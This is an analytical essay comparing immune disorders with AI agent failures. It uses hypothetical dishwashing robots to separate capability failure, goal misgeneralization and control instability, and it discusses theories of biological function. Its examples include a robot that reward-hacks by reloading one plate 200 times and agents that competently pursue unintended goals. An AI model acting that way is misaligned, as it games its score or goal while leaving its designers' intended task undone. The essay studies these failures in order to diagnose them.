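# Immune pathologies as a template for telling capability failure from goal misdirection in AI agents

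## What are the three kinds of failure, and why tell them apart?

The immune system, which protects the body from infection and damage, can go wrong in several ways. Some people are born without part of it and repeatedly fall ill from ordinary bacteria. In other people every part works, but the system attacks something harmless, such as pollen. Sometimes a response to a real threat keeps growing until it injures the patient.

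AI agents, programs that choose actions to bring about some result, also seem to have different kinds of failure. An agent may lack the skill for its task. It may skilfully pursue a result that its designers never intended. Or it may have the skill and the right aim but over-correct, with disastrous results. It is an open question whether these failures match the immune ones closely enough to help diagnose an agent. The match is a proposal, not an established theory in immunology or machine learning.

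### An infection from start to finish

In influenza, for example, the virus binds to cells lining the upper airway, enters them and releases its genetic material, RNA, which the cells then copy. Sensor proteins detect the viral RNA, as *Broadly Protective Strategies Against Influenza Viruses* describes, and trigger the production of cytokines, the signalling proteins that immune cells use to excite or restrain one another. This early stage is innate immunity, which *Introduction to immunology and immune disorders* (Marshall, Upton and colleagues, 2024) describes as a defence that acts within hours and responds to chemical features that many microbes share. The first cytokines draw more immune cells to the site and help cause fever.

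Adaptive immunity is slower and far more specific. Each T cell carries a single type of receptor, which fits one particular molecular structure, its antigen. Dendritic cells carry pieces of virus from the airway to the lymph nodes, where, according to *Review of Influenza Virus Vaccines*, they activate T cells. To be activated, a T cell needs a second signal as well as a fit between its receptor and the antigen. In *Multiscale information processing in the immune system*, Navarro Quiroz, Villarreal Camacho and colleagues (2025) treat this second signal as a check on whether activation is warranted, since without it even a strong antigen signal can leave the cell unresponsive.

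T cells that pass the check divide rapidly. Killer T cells make infected cells self-destruct. Helper T cells release cytokines that direct other cells, including B cells. The B cells mature into plasma cells and release antibodies, proteins that stick to the virus and keep it out of cells. In a first infection, the innate response and killer T cells clear most of the virus. Antibodies arrive later, but *Does homologous reinfection drive multiple-wave influenza outbreaks?* notes that they can persist for years and prevent reinfection by the same strain.

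Then the response has to stop. Most of the T cells that responded die, and a few survive as memory cells. Regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells, may help end the response. In *Cytokine Storm*, Fajgenbaum and June (2020) write that a healthy response is proportionate to the amount of pathogen and that the system returns to rest afterwards.

Immune tolerance is the set of mechanisms that stop the immune system from attacking the body's own tissue and harmless substances such as food. Part of it operates in the thymus, the organ in the chest where T cells mature. Giardino, Gallo and colleagues (2016), in *Unbalanced Immune System*, explain that developing T cells which recognise the body's own antigens receive a signal to die there. Some escape, and regulatory T cells restrain them elsewhere in the body. Shimon Sakaguchi discovered these regulatory cells in 1995, when many researchers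 thought that tolerance depended only on the thymus (Karolinska Institutet, *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, 2025). Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell later traced a severe autoimmune disease, in mice and in humans, to a gene they named Foxp3, and Sakaguchi showed that this gene governs the development of regulatory T cells. The mechanisms that control what the immune system attacks are therefore separate from its means of attack, and they can fail while the means of attack still work.

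### Three patients

In 1952 the American paediatrician Ogden Bruton reported the case of an eight-year-old boy who had suffered repeated bacterial infections since the age of four. *Revisiting X-linked agammaglobulinemia* (Kanegane, Tanita and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case. Bruton separated the proteins in the boy's serum and found no gamma globulin, the fraction that contains antibodies and normally makes up 10.5 to 20.3 per cent of serum protein. Injections of gamma globulin from healthy donors raised the figure to 4.6 per cent. This was less than half the normal minimum, but it was enough to stop the recurrent infections.

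The boy's disease, X-linked agammaglobulinaemia, is an inborn error of immunity, an inherited defect in a gene that the immune system needs. Two research groups identified the gene, now called BTK, in 1993. Without a working copy, B cells stall early in their development, and *Inborn errors of human B cell development, differentiation, and function* reports that the number in circulation falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Symptoms usually appear 6 to 12 months after birth, according to *Fatal X-linked agammaglobulinemia complicated by septic shock*, because until then the child has antibodies from the mother. As with Bruton's injections, the child copes while someone else supplies the antibodies. Donated antibody is still the main treatment.

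In grass-pollen allergy, by contrast, recognition, activation and attack all work. Charles Blackley proved in 1873 that pollen causes hay fever, and in 1911 Leonard Noon treated patients by injecting them with grass-pollen extracts. Noon believed that pollen contains a toxin "innocuous to normal individuals" (Gutermuth, Grosber and colleagues, 2022, *111 years of allergen-immunotherapy*). He was wrong about the toxin, but he was right that the same pollen troubles some people and not others, which is what needs explaining. In an allergic person, plasma cells make a class of antibody called IgE against the pollen, and the IgE attaches to mast cells in the tissues. When pollen arrives again, it links the attached antibodies together, and the mast cells release histamine and other substances that widen blood vessels and inflame the nose and eyes. Marshall and colleagues point out that mast cells,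 and the wider immune response that includes IgE, are essential against many parasites.

Antihistamines ease allergy symptoms without changing the disease. Allergen immunotherapy, the descendant of Noon's injections, changes the immune response itself. In *Patients' perspective on allergen immunotherapy for respiratory allergy*, Catamerò, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025) describe how repeated doses of the allergen shift the immune system towards tolerance, partly by expanding the population of regulatory T cells. Lasting benefit generally takes at least three years of treatment and is limited to the allergen injected. This specificity matters for the comparison because it means the treatment changes what the immune system responds to without weakening it overall.

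The third patient is Emily Whitehead, who in 2012 was six years old and had leukaemia that chemotherapy had failed to control. A team from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania took some of her T cells, gave them an engineered receptor for a protein on the surface of the cancer cells, and returned them to her over three days. She soon developed a high fever, her blood pressure collapsed and she had trouble breathing. Within days her family was preparing for her death. Then a test showed a particularly high level of one cytokine, interleukin-6, which an arthritis drug, tocilizumab, happened to block. Emily improved within hours of receiving it, and the engineered cells still eradicated the leukaemia. Ten years later she was still free of cancer.

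The engineered cells had the right target and more than enough power, but the response nearly killed Emily. *Cytokine storm and COVID-19* describes the mechanism as a positive feedback loop in which cytokines activate white blood cells, which release more cytokines, which activate more cells. Fajgenbaum and June (Carl June helped develop Emily's treatment) add that in every form of cytokine storm, the negative feedback that should restrain the response has also failed. Healthy people can have storms too, as volunteers did in 2006 after receiving the antibody TGN1412. Emily's case is clearer than most. Fajgenbaum and June concede that no definition of a cytokine storm is widely accepted, and that the line between a storm and a vigorous response to a severe infection is blurry.

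This grouping differs from the usual one. Marshall and colleagues divide immune disease into overactive responses, attacks on the self and ineffective responses, and they count hay fever as overactive. This report groups hay fever with autoimmune disease, as a working response to the wrong target, because no amount of response to pollen would be right. The regrouping is reasonable, but it is a choice, and it already favours the distinction that matters for agents.

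### One robot, three kitchens

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and training adjusts the policy over many attempts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The designers then deploy the agent, usually in situations that differ somewhat from those in training. This difference is called distribution shift.

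The designers of a hypothetical household robot want it to wash dirty dishes, which is the intended objective. They train it in fifty mock kitchens, giving it one point for each dirty dish it puts in the dishwasher and nothing for a clean one. Every dish on the training tables is dirty. The robot does very well in training, but when three families each buy one, all three have no clean plates at dinner.

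The first family owns clear glass plates. The robot's vision system was trained on white china and cannot find the edges of the glass, so the gripper misses and the dirty plates stay on the table. This is a capability failure, meaning the agent does badly because it cannot do what the task requires in that situation.

The second family lays the table early. The robot loads the clean plates neatly, without chipping any, and starts the machine. In training, "wash the dirty dishes" and "put whatever is on the table in the dishwasher" earned exactly the same score, and training happened to produce a robot that does the second. That is its behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what it does. This failure is goal misdirection, which means that the agent acts competently towards a goal other than the intended one, whatever the cause. It is also goal misgeneralization, a narrower category,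 because the reward was correct and the wrong goal only became apparent in a new situation. If the designers had carelessly given a point for every dish, clean or dirty, the reward would be at fault, but the failure would still be goal misdirection.

The third family has heavy stoneware. The robot stacks the dirty plates on a tray and levels the tray whenever it tilts, but under this weight every correction goes too far. If each correction is two and a half times the tilt, a tilt of 1 degree to the left becomes 1.5 degrees to the right, then 2.25 to the left, then about 3.4 to the right, and after a few more swings the plates fall. If each correction were one and a half times the tilt, the tray would still overshoot, but each tilt would be half the previous one and the tray would settle. Control instability is a feedback loop in which a small disturbance grows instead of dying away.

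Machine-learning researchers already separate capability failure from goal misdirection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently outside its training situations from one that competently pursues the wrong goal there. Its example is a toy environment built by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. During testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agents still competently collected keys, most of which they could no longer use. This scheme doesn't include the third kind of failure, control instability. That idea comes from control engineering, and its relevance to trained agents needs evidence of its own.

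### Why the kind of failure matters

Ngo and colleagues give a reason to care about the distinction. An agent might plan with two learned models. The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the probability of each next state of the world from the previous state and the action taken. The reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates how much reward a state brings. The agent uses the transition model to predict where various plans would lead, scores those futures with the reward model, and follows the plan with the best score.

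If an agent fails because it predicts badly, improving its transition model will probably make it fail less. But if its reward model is systematically biased, better prediction can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot in the second kitchen grips a plate successfully six times in ten, so it removes about six of ten clean plates from the table. An upgrade that better predicts the gripper's effects raises the success rate to 95 per cent, and the robot now removes nine or ten. In a test kitchen where every dish is dirty, the same upgrade would look like only an improvement, and the engineers would ship it.

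This is a theoretical argument about how such a planner would behave, and it applies most clearly to agents with separate components for predictions and goals. Many agents are a single neural network with no separate reward model to inspect. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could still represent goals implicitly, but they call the extent to which existing networks do so an open question. For these agents, researchers have to infer the kind of failure from behaviour and other tests. The case of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent ran past the coin it was meant to collect, shows that this is difficult.

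Doctors face a similar problem with more at stake. Fajgenbaum and June write that a cytokine storm caused by sepsis is difficult to distinguish from one caused by engineered T cells using clinical features alone, yet drugs that suppress the immune system could harm a patient with a blood infection. The two storms are the same kind of immune failure with different causes, so correctly identifying the kind of failure may not be enough to choose a treatment.

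### The proposed pairing

| Immune failure | Agent failure | What has gone wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-linked agammaglobulinaemia | Capability failure (glass plates) | A needed part or skill is missing | Supply the part; train the skill |
| Grass-pollen allergy | Goal misdirection (clean plates) | A working system acts on the wrong target | Change the target; added power may do harm |
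| Cytokine storm | Control instability (stoneware) | The response feeds its own growth | Damp the loop |

Almost any two sets of three could fill a table like this, so the pairing is useful only if the same questions and tests can sort both immune disorders and agent failures. Does performance recover when somebody supplies the missing part, as it did for Bruton's patient and as it should for a robot with a better camera? Does the system still act skilfully, but on something it should have left alone? Does a small disturbance grow if nobody intervenes? If the immune disorders can be told apart only by blood tests that have no counterpart in an agent, the comparison provides little more than vivid names.

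The categories also have to predict which remedies work. Training on scenes with clean plates on the table should fix the second robot and do nothing for the third, and gentler corrections should do the reverse. If remedies work or fail regardless of category, the categories aren't useful. Giardino and colleagues find that inherited immune deficiency and autoimmune disease often occur in the same patient, which is already a reason for caution on the immune side.

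## By what standard is a response broken, or working but misdirected?

Bruton's patient lacked antibodies, and a hay fever patient makes antibodies against pollen. A chemist could describe both bodies completely without implying that anything is wrong with either. Calling a part broken, or working but misdirected, requires a standard that the body fails to meet. The same is true of the robot that puts clean plates in the dishwasher. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about where such a standard could come from, and the most useful answer here is historical.

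### What a part is for

The selected function of a trait is the effect for which past natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the noise made no difference, so the heart's function is to pump. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a more general definition, which is roughly that an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that had that effect, and if it exists partly because they had it.

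The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed defining a part's function without reference to history, as whatever the part can contribute to some capacity of the larger system. On this definition, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, and a heart too diseased to pump has no pumping function. Millikan objects that the diseased heart is still for pumping, just as a can opener that opens no cans is still for opening them. A part must have a function before it can fail to perform it. Millikan accepts an odd consequence of her own view, which bases function on history. If a perfect copy of a person came together by accident, its heart would pump but would have no function, because it would have no ancestors.

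Another alternative is to define normal function statistically. On Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory, a part functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction about as well as is typical for the organism's species, age and sex. In *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, Griffiths and Matthewson point out that almost everyone has osteoarthritis by the age of 80, so by this measure it would count as normal. Selected function is a better standard because it classes osteoarthritis as a dysfunction, since ancestors benefited from joints that moved freely and never from stiff, painful ones. Losing the ability to digest lactose also becomes common with age, as it has among most East Asian adults, but it isn't a dysfunction, because a mammal saves resources by no longer making the enzyme after weaning.

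What is typical for an agent is a poor standard for judging whether it is behaving correctly. If every robot of a certain model loads clean plates into the dishwasher, that behavior is typical of the model, but it still leaves families without plates to eat from.

### When a sound part meets the wrong conditions

Even a sound part does its job only in certain circumstances. Millikan uses "Normal conditions", with a capital N, for the circumstances in which a trait historically did its job, which may differ from what is usual today. *Biofunctions* (Millikan, 2021) uses this idea to separate two kinds of failure. A deaf ear is malformed, so it can't enable hearing, although that is still its function. Other items fail "through no abnormality of their own", only because the background conditions that helped their ancestors are absent. The same essay lists conditions that a washing machine's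 designers take for granted, including a level floor and about 110 volts. A sound machine may wash nothing on a pitching ship because the floor doesn't stay level.

This looks like exactly the split that the comparison needs, with lost ability on one side and misdirection on the other. Unfortunately it isn't.

In each of the three kitchens, the robot works as it did in training but meets glass, clean plates or heavy stoneware for the first time. If the training kitchens count as their history, all three robots are sound machines outside their Normal conditions. Only a robot with a defect such as a cracked lens would be broken in Millikan's sense. X-linked agammaglobulinaemia does involve a broken part, since the patient has no working copy of the BTK gene. The proposed pairing of that disease with the glass plates therefore matches a defective part with a sound part outside its Normal conditions.

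The robot's failures with glass plates and clean plates differ in how far it gets through a series of functions. According to Millikan, most traits have such a series, running from immediate functions to more remote ones, with each helping to bring about the next. The robot has to find a plate, grip it and load it, so that there are clean plates at dinner. With glass plates, the series stops at the first step. With clean plates, the robot finds, grips and loads perfectly, and only the last effect is missing, because loading a plate helps with dinner only if the plate was dirty.

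The immune cases divide in the same way. In agammaglobulinaemia the series stops early because B cells fail to mature. In hay fever every step from antibody to inflammation works, but there is no parasite to expel. So a response is misdirected when its immediate steps succeed but no longer bring the benefit they used to. It is broken when those steps fail, which means the system has lost an ability or never had it.

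A weakness of this test is that anyone can divide a series into smaller steps until some of them succeed. For example, the gripper that missed the glass plate still closed correctly. An investigator therefore has to decide which steps count before looking at the failure, and someone else may reasonably choose different ones.

### Four ways of going wrong

Matthewson and Griffiths later widened the standard. In *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), they argue that biology has two sources of norms, which together generate four ways for an organism to go wrong. The sources are evolutionary history, meaning what selection favoured in the past, and fitness, meaning whether the organism will leave descendants. Veit (2021) sets out and defends their cases in *Biological normativity*.

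Judged by selection history, a problem can be a mechanism failure or the result of an "abNormal environment". In mechanism failure, a part can't do what selection favoured it for. Mice of the db/db strain, for example, have faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, and they become obese. In an abNormal environment, the part works but the conditions it depends on are missing. Male glow-worms, for example, fail to find mates where there is artificial light at night. In humans, carbon monoxide poisoning is an example, because every organ may be working as it evolved to work, but in air it did not evolve to handle.

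Inhospitable environment and heuristic failure are the two kinds of failure judged by fitness, and by this standard an organism can fail even though it may have done nothing wrong. A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces fewer seeds than its relatives on better ground. The species has grown on poor ground before, and flowering early is the right response to it, but the plant still does badly.

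A heuristic failure occurs when a response that was likely to help turns out not to. Water fleas grow defensive spikes if their mothers met many predators. Growing the spikes takes resources, which are wasted if the predators then go away. Matthewson and Griffiths see the same pattern in the Dutch famine of 1944 to 1945. They cite the hypothesis that a fetus whose mother is underfed develops a metabolism suited to scarcity. Food became plentiful again after the famine, and a significant proportion of the children conceived during it later developed obesity, diabetes or heart disease.

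Matthewson and Griffiths hold that a condition can be pathological only if a part fails to produce its selected effect, the organism's fitness falls, or both. This standard is very permissive, since any animal that eats slightly less than usual has lost a little fitness, and nobody would call it diseased. They accept that a cut-off is needed, suggest borrowing a statistical one, and add that sharp boundaries are rare in biology.

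The philosopher Peter Schwartz thinks that they have confused something going wrong *for* an organism with something being wrong *with* it. Things go wrong for the monkey flower on bad soil, for example, though nothing is wrong with the plant. For Schwartz, disease requires something wrong with the organism, and of the four ways of going wrong, only mechanism failure clearly qualifies. He also suspects that the other three are perspectives that biologists adopt, or loose ways of talking, rather than objective claims.

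Veit replies that vague or metaphorical language can still be scientific, and that if nature has no sharp lines, an accurate theory won't have them either. Veit also disputes Schwartz's suggestion that a universal epidemic lasting for generations might count as a new norm of health. Biologists who study parasites need to be able to say that a whole population is infected and harmed by the infection.

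Veit is persuasive about parasites, but the argument doesn't affect the difference between "for" and "with". Veit defends a broad concept of pathology, which can still contain important divisions. Schwartz's is probably the most important one for anyone who has to repair something. The monkey flower has nothing to fix. Likewise, a robot in a kitchen with no dishwasher will wash no dishes, and an engineer who retrains it has misunderstood the problem. Engineers should check whether a task was possible before asking whether the agent lacked the ability or had the wrong goal.

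### Where the three patients fall

X-linked agammaglobulinaemia, like the obesity of the db/db mouse, is clearly a mechanism failure. It also shows why the standard can't simply be visible harm. Antibodies from a mother or a donor can keep a patient well while the patient's own B cells still fail to make them.

Hay fever is hard to classify because the answer depends on which mechanism one examines. The IgE antibodies and mast cells respond to pollen as they would to a parasite, so if they are working properly, the problem must lie in their circumstances. But people have long been exposed to grass pollen, so the abNormal condition would have to be something else, perhaps the shortage of parasites in modern life, and that explanation would need its own evidence.

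One job of regulatory T cells is to maintain tolerance by restraining responses to harmless substances. In a hay fever patient they have not done this, either because of a defect or because the right conditions were missing. Immunotherapy works partly by expanding the population of these cells, which suggests that tolerance is at least a good place to intervene. "A working response to the wrong target" is therefore a fair description of the machinery of attack, but not of the whole immune system, because the part that maintains tolerance has failed.

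The same would be true of a misdirected agent that had one component for choosing goals and another for pursuing them.

Cytokine storms are the hardest to classify because they fall under several headings. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* (Alcock and Masters, 2021) gives more than one explanation for why evolution would leave people with a response that can kill them. One is that people sometimes meet conditions their ancestors never met. When doctors give penicillin for syphilis, the bacteria die suddenly and expose molecules that the immune system could not previously reach. The patient may develop a fever and dangerously low blood pressure, and some patients have died. This reaction happens only with antimicrobial drugs, so the environment is abNormal in the strict sense. Emily Whitehead's engineered T cells are an even clearer case, because no human ancestor had such cells.

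Another explanation is that a strong immune response is a gamble. It injures both the patient and the pathogen, but it helps on average because it usually harms the pathogen more. Alcock and Masters compare it to trade sanctions. Some deaths from COVID-19 may result from gambles that went badly, which would make them heuristic failures. When the feedback that normally restrains cytokines is defective, the cytokine storm is a mechanism failure.

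The four headings classify why an organism falls short of a norm. A runaway response is a pattern over time that can arise for any of those reasons, so control instability does not belong on the same list as capability failure and goal misdirection. Finding it requires a different kind of evidence, about whether a disturbance grows.

### Why one false alarm proves little

A single immune attack on something harmless is not necessarily a failure of any kind, according to *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018). People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because one that never did so might also miss a fire.

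The argument takes a few lines of arithmetic. An animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs C_R whether or not there is a lion. Staying put costs nothing if there is no lion and C_D if there is. If p is the probability of a lion, staying put costs p × C_D on average. Assuming that running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever

p > C_R / C_D.

In Nesse's example, running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent.

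Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of these responses will be false alarms. Strictly, that holds only for noises right at the threshold, because more suspicious noises more often turn out to be lions. But the share can still be very high. Suppose that an animal hears 1,000 noises, of which 900 carry a 2 per cent chance of a lion and 100 carry a 50 per cent chance. On average there are 68 lions. If running costs 1 and an attack costs 100:

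| Rule | Average total cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | 6,800 | 0 |
| Run only from the 50 per cent noises | 1,900 | 50 of 100 |
| Run from every noise | 1,000 | 932 of 1,000 |

The best of these rules is wrong 93 per cent of the time. An animal that runs only when it has good reason to loses almost twice as much, even though its behaviour looks far more sensible.

The immune system has a similar problem. According to EvMedReview, a response that is too weak or too specific lets pathogens win, and one that is too strong or too indiscriminate damages the body. Metcalf, Tate and Graham analysed this problem in 2017 with signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding under uncertainty. Alcock and Masters conclude that blocking a defence because it looks excessive can be dangerous. In severe sepsis, high levels of the cytokine TNF go with a higher risk of death, yet in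 a trial published in 1996, patients who received a TNF-blocking drug died more often than those who received a placebo. Some responses really are excessive, though. The steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths from COVID-19, but only among patients who already needed oxygen or a ventilator.

The principle applies only when the response does much less harm than the threat. If the response does 50 units of harm and the threat does 100, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A cytokine storm may kill the patient, so it doesn't meet this condition. The threshold also depends on how often the response works. If running saves the animal only half the time, the threshold doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

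It also doesn't excuse a system that could easily do better. Nesse notes that more information reduces false alarms without any loss of safety. One sneeze at pollen could be a false alarm from a well-set system. Twenty years of sneezing every June is harder to defend on those grounds, given that most people breathe the same pollen without trouble. We should judge the rule behind the response by how it performs over many occasions, compared with the other rules available.

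This complicates the case of the clean plates. Suppose that serving dinner on a dirty plate is 100 times as bad for the family as washing a clean one. A robot whose goal is to wash only dirty dishes, but which can't see well in the evening light, should load any plate with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dirty. It will therefore load many clean plates. Someone who saw it do so once couldn't tell it from a robot that has learned to load whatever is on the table. Testing both robots under a bright lamp with an obviously spotless plate should distinguish them, because only the second would load it.

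### Three standards for an agent

An agent has no evolutionary past to consult, unless training counts as one. It does have designers, and this produces more standards, not fewer.

We can judge an agent's behavior against the designers' intention, the specified reward (the formula or program that scored the agent during training), or the goal the agent learned. People who say that an agent "did the wrong thing" often don't say which of these standards they mean, and the judgment can depend on which one they use.

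Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the designers intend and the reward they specify, so that outcomes they do not want receive high scores. Reward hacking is earning a high score through that mismatch. Imagine a fourth robot, whose scoring program adds a point each time a dirty dish enters the dishwasher but does not check whether it is the same dish. If the table has twelve dirty dishes, loading each one once earns 12 points. The robot finds that it can earn 200 by lifting one greasy plate in and out 200 times. This is a great success by the standard of the reward, but it leaves eleven dirty dishes on the table.

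Goal misgeneralization is different, because the agent fails by the reward as well as by its designers' intent. The robot in the second kitchen would score zero for what it did with the clean plates, and it succeeds only by the standard of the goal it happened to learn.

| What the robot does | Designers' intention | Specified reward | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts one greasy plate in and out (reward hacking) | Fails | Meets | Meets |
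| Loads clean plates (goal misgeneralization) | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Misses glass plates (capability failure) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Drops the stoneware (control instability) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last two rows are identical because a robot that can't find the plate and a robot that shakes it off the tray both fail by every standard, including their own. We can use these standards to tell a competent agent with the wrong goal from an agent that fails at its own goal, but not to tell whether the second agent failed because of a missing skill or an over-correcting loop. The same limit applied to the cytokine storm.

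The table also shows why watching the robot isn't always enough to classify its failure. The robot in the second kitchen could behave identically under the careless reward that also counts clean dishes, but its behaviour would then meet the specified reward, and the failure would belong in the first row instead of the second. Somebody has to read the scoring program to know which failure it was.

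The philosopher Elselijn Kingma has pressed a standard objection to selected function, which is that most of the relevant history is lost. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* answers that the recent past is often clear enough, since for many of an animal's parts it's obvious how the animal would suffer if each stopped working. Engineers are usually better off, because they can keep the reward formula and run it on any new behaviour.

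The designers' intention is the harder standard to pin down. They may never have thought about whether the robot should wash a clean plate that had stood on a dusty shelf for a year. Griffiths and Matthewson describe a similar difficulty with lactose. Whether an adult who can't digest it has a dysfunction depends on ancestry, and for somebody of mixed ancestry there may be no definite answer. They take this vagueness to be a fact about the world and not a flaw in the theory. The dusty plate seems to be the same sort of case, and some failures will be impossible to classify because nobody settled what would count as success.

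### Does natural selection stand in for the designers or for the reward?

A serious objection to this comparison is that reward hacking may have no counterpart in the immune system. Natural selection preserves whatever leaves descendants, and training strengthens whatever earns reward, but neither process involves any understanding of what the result is for. If selected function is the biological version of the specified reward, then nothing in the immune system corresponds to the designers' intention. An immune response that achieves exactly what selection favoured would then be working properly by definition.

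Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, shut down their immune systems in the breeding season and die at the end of it. Griffiths and Matthewson identify the function of the shutdown as freeing energy for sperm production, fighting and mating. By the standard of selected function, the animal is working properly even if its keeper wants it to live, because the keeper's wishes are not part of its biology.

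One reply is to judge the response by the purposes of an animal's keeper or, for human patients, those of medicine, even if evolution has none. The patient's welfare could then take the place of the designers' intention. The psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a failure of evolved function that people also judge to be harmful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* notes that even philosophers who treat malfunction as objective often concede that calling it bad for someone involves values. The substitution only partly works, because designers write a reward to get what they want and can make a mistake in writing it. Nobody set up natural selection on behalf of patients, so it can't be a mistaken attempt to serve them.

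A better reply is that the immune system also undergoes selection within a single life. The body makes a great variety of T cells. The thymus removes many that would attack the body, and when an infection later occurs, the few that recognize it multiply. This process is much more like training than evolution is, because it strengthens or removes variants according to local signals and produces a collection of cells that no ancestor had.

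On this reading, all three standards apply to the immune system, with natural selection in the role of the designers. Selection produced the machinery that issues the signals, as the designers produced the reward. The intention corresponds to the function that machinery was selected for, which is to protect the body without wrecking it. The specified reward corresponds to the signals that make cells multiply or die, and the learned goal corresponds to the resulting collection of cells.

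There is some precedent for giving evolution and a team of engineers the same role in a theory of function. *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020) revives the work of a French philosopher who held that functions come from selection and counted both natural selection and intelligent design as selection. Millikan also extends the theory to artifacts and to entirely new things. If a device has the function of producing items that do something, each item takes its function from the device's. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that this covers the products of selection within one lifetime. An antibody against grass pollen can therefore have a function, and fail at it, even if no earlier human ever made that antibody.

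The reply is limited because evolution has no intentions and its standard is reproduction, not anyone's welfare, as the antechinus shows. Where the two conflict, a doctor still needs a standard from outside biology. But the reply does give reward hacking an immune counterpart, which complicates the proposed pairing. In a hay fever patient, the B cells that make antibodies against pollen multiplied because they satisfied the local signals, although they protected the patient from nothing. That looks more like reward hacking than goal misgeneralization. If the same cells had first multiplied in response to a real parasite, and only later bound a pollen protein that resembled it, the signals would have been correct at the time and the case would look like goal misgeneralization. Both are goal misdirection, so the broad pairing still holds. Choosing between them requires knowing what the cells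 were responding to when they first multiplied, which the patient's symptoms don't reveal.

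## Do immune diseases fall into one kind at a time?

Bruton's patient, the person with hay fever and Emily Whitehead are easy to tell apart because each had mainly one thing wrong. If most patients had several things wrong at once, the three-way split would be much less useful. People with inborn errors of immunity make a good test because they all have a faulty part in their immune system. If a faulty part only reduced the immune system's abilities, these people would catch more infections than others, but their immune systems would be no more likely to attack their own bodies.

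### How often a faulty immune system attacks the body

In *Mapping the landscape of autoimmunity and autoinflammation in inborn errors of immunity*, Tahiat, Touri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 825 Algerian patients registered at a hospital in Algiers between June 2017 and June 2025. The patients had more than 80 different disorders. The researchers checked each patient for two kinds of complication. In autoimmune disease, antibodies or T cells attack the body's own tissue, which is a response to the wrong target. In autoinflammatory disease, such as inflammatory bowel disease, the inflammation is excessive but need not have a specific target. This is closer to a runaway response, although bowel inflammation that lasts for years is different from a cytokine storm.

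At least one of these complications affected 217 patients, or 26.3 per cent. Of these, 137 had only autoimmune disease, 54 had only autoinflammatory disease, and 26 had both.

The rate depended on which part was faulty. Two other registries allow a comparison. *Frequency and Manifestations of Autoimmunity Among Children* (Massaad, Zainal and Al-Herz, 2020) counted autoimmune disease among 286 children in Kuwait. *Inborn errors of immunity* (Kindle, Alligon and colleagues, 2025) covers 30,628 patients in 33 countries, most of them European, but it reports immune dysregulation, a broader term for misdirected or excessive responses, and only at the onset of illness.

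| Faulty part | Algeria, at any time | Kuwait, at any time | Europe, at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells, usually with B cells (combined immunodeficiency) | 30.8% of 208 | 19.4% of 103 | 22.5% |
| Antibodies | 31.3% of 198 | 14.3% of 35 | 19.7% |
| Phagocytes, the cells that swallow microbes | 24.2% of 33 | 9.5% of 21 | 13.8% |
| Complement, blood proteins that help destroy microbes | 7.7% of 155 | 33.3% of 12 | 11.7% |

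Complement deficiency has the lowest rate in Algeria and the highest of these four in Kuwait, probably because the mix of diseases differs. In Algeria, 115 of the 155 patients had hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder that seldom comes with autoimmune disease. In Kuwait, all four affected children lacked a different complement protein, C4. Rates also vary within antibody deficiency. In the Algerian cohort, a third of the 81 patients with common variable immunodeficiency had a complication, compared with only 2 of the 22 with agammaglobulinaemia, the group that includes Bruton's disease. The rate for a whole category is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any one disease in it.

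In an earlier Algerian study, *Diagnostic and Predictive Contribution of Autoantibodies Screening in a Large Series*, Tahiat, Yagoubi and colleagues (2021) tested 299 patients for 54 autoantibodies (antibodies against the body's own molecules) and found autoimmune disease in 27.4 per cent. This is weak confirmation of the later study's overall figure, because many of the patients are probably the same people. The two studies share a hospital and a lead author, and the earlier one recruited patients between 2018 and 2020, within the period of the later one. The antibody results are more informative, because they indicate that some misdirection is compatible with good health. At least one autoantibody turned up in 32.4 per cent of patients but also in 15.8 per cent of 120 healthy volunteers, and 30 of the 97 patients who had autoantibodies had no autoimmune disease.

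All these figures describe diagnosed patients, and autoimmune disease is one of the things that lead to a diagnosis. In the 2025 cohort, an autoimmune or autoinflammatory complication was the first sign of illness in 110 of the 217 affected patients. If we assume, as an extreme case, that nobody would have discovered the immune defect in those 110 people without the complication, leaving them out gives 107 affected patients among 715, or 15 per cent.

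Other biases work in the opposite direction. Half of the Algerian patients had been followed for 18 months or less, so some will develop autoimmune disease later. According to *Is Graves' disease a primary immunodeficiency?*, many people with an inherited immune defect have only autoimmune disease, and in some patients doctors never look for the defect. *Autoimmunity and inborn errors of immunity* (Elamine, Benhsaien and colleagues, 2026) compares registries in which the share of patients with autoimmune disease ranges from 4.2 per cent in Tunisia to 26.2 per cent in France.

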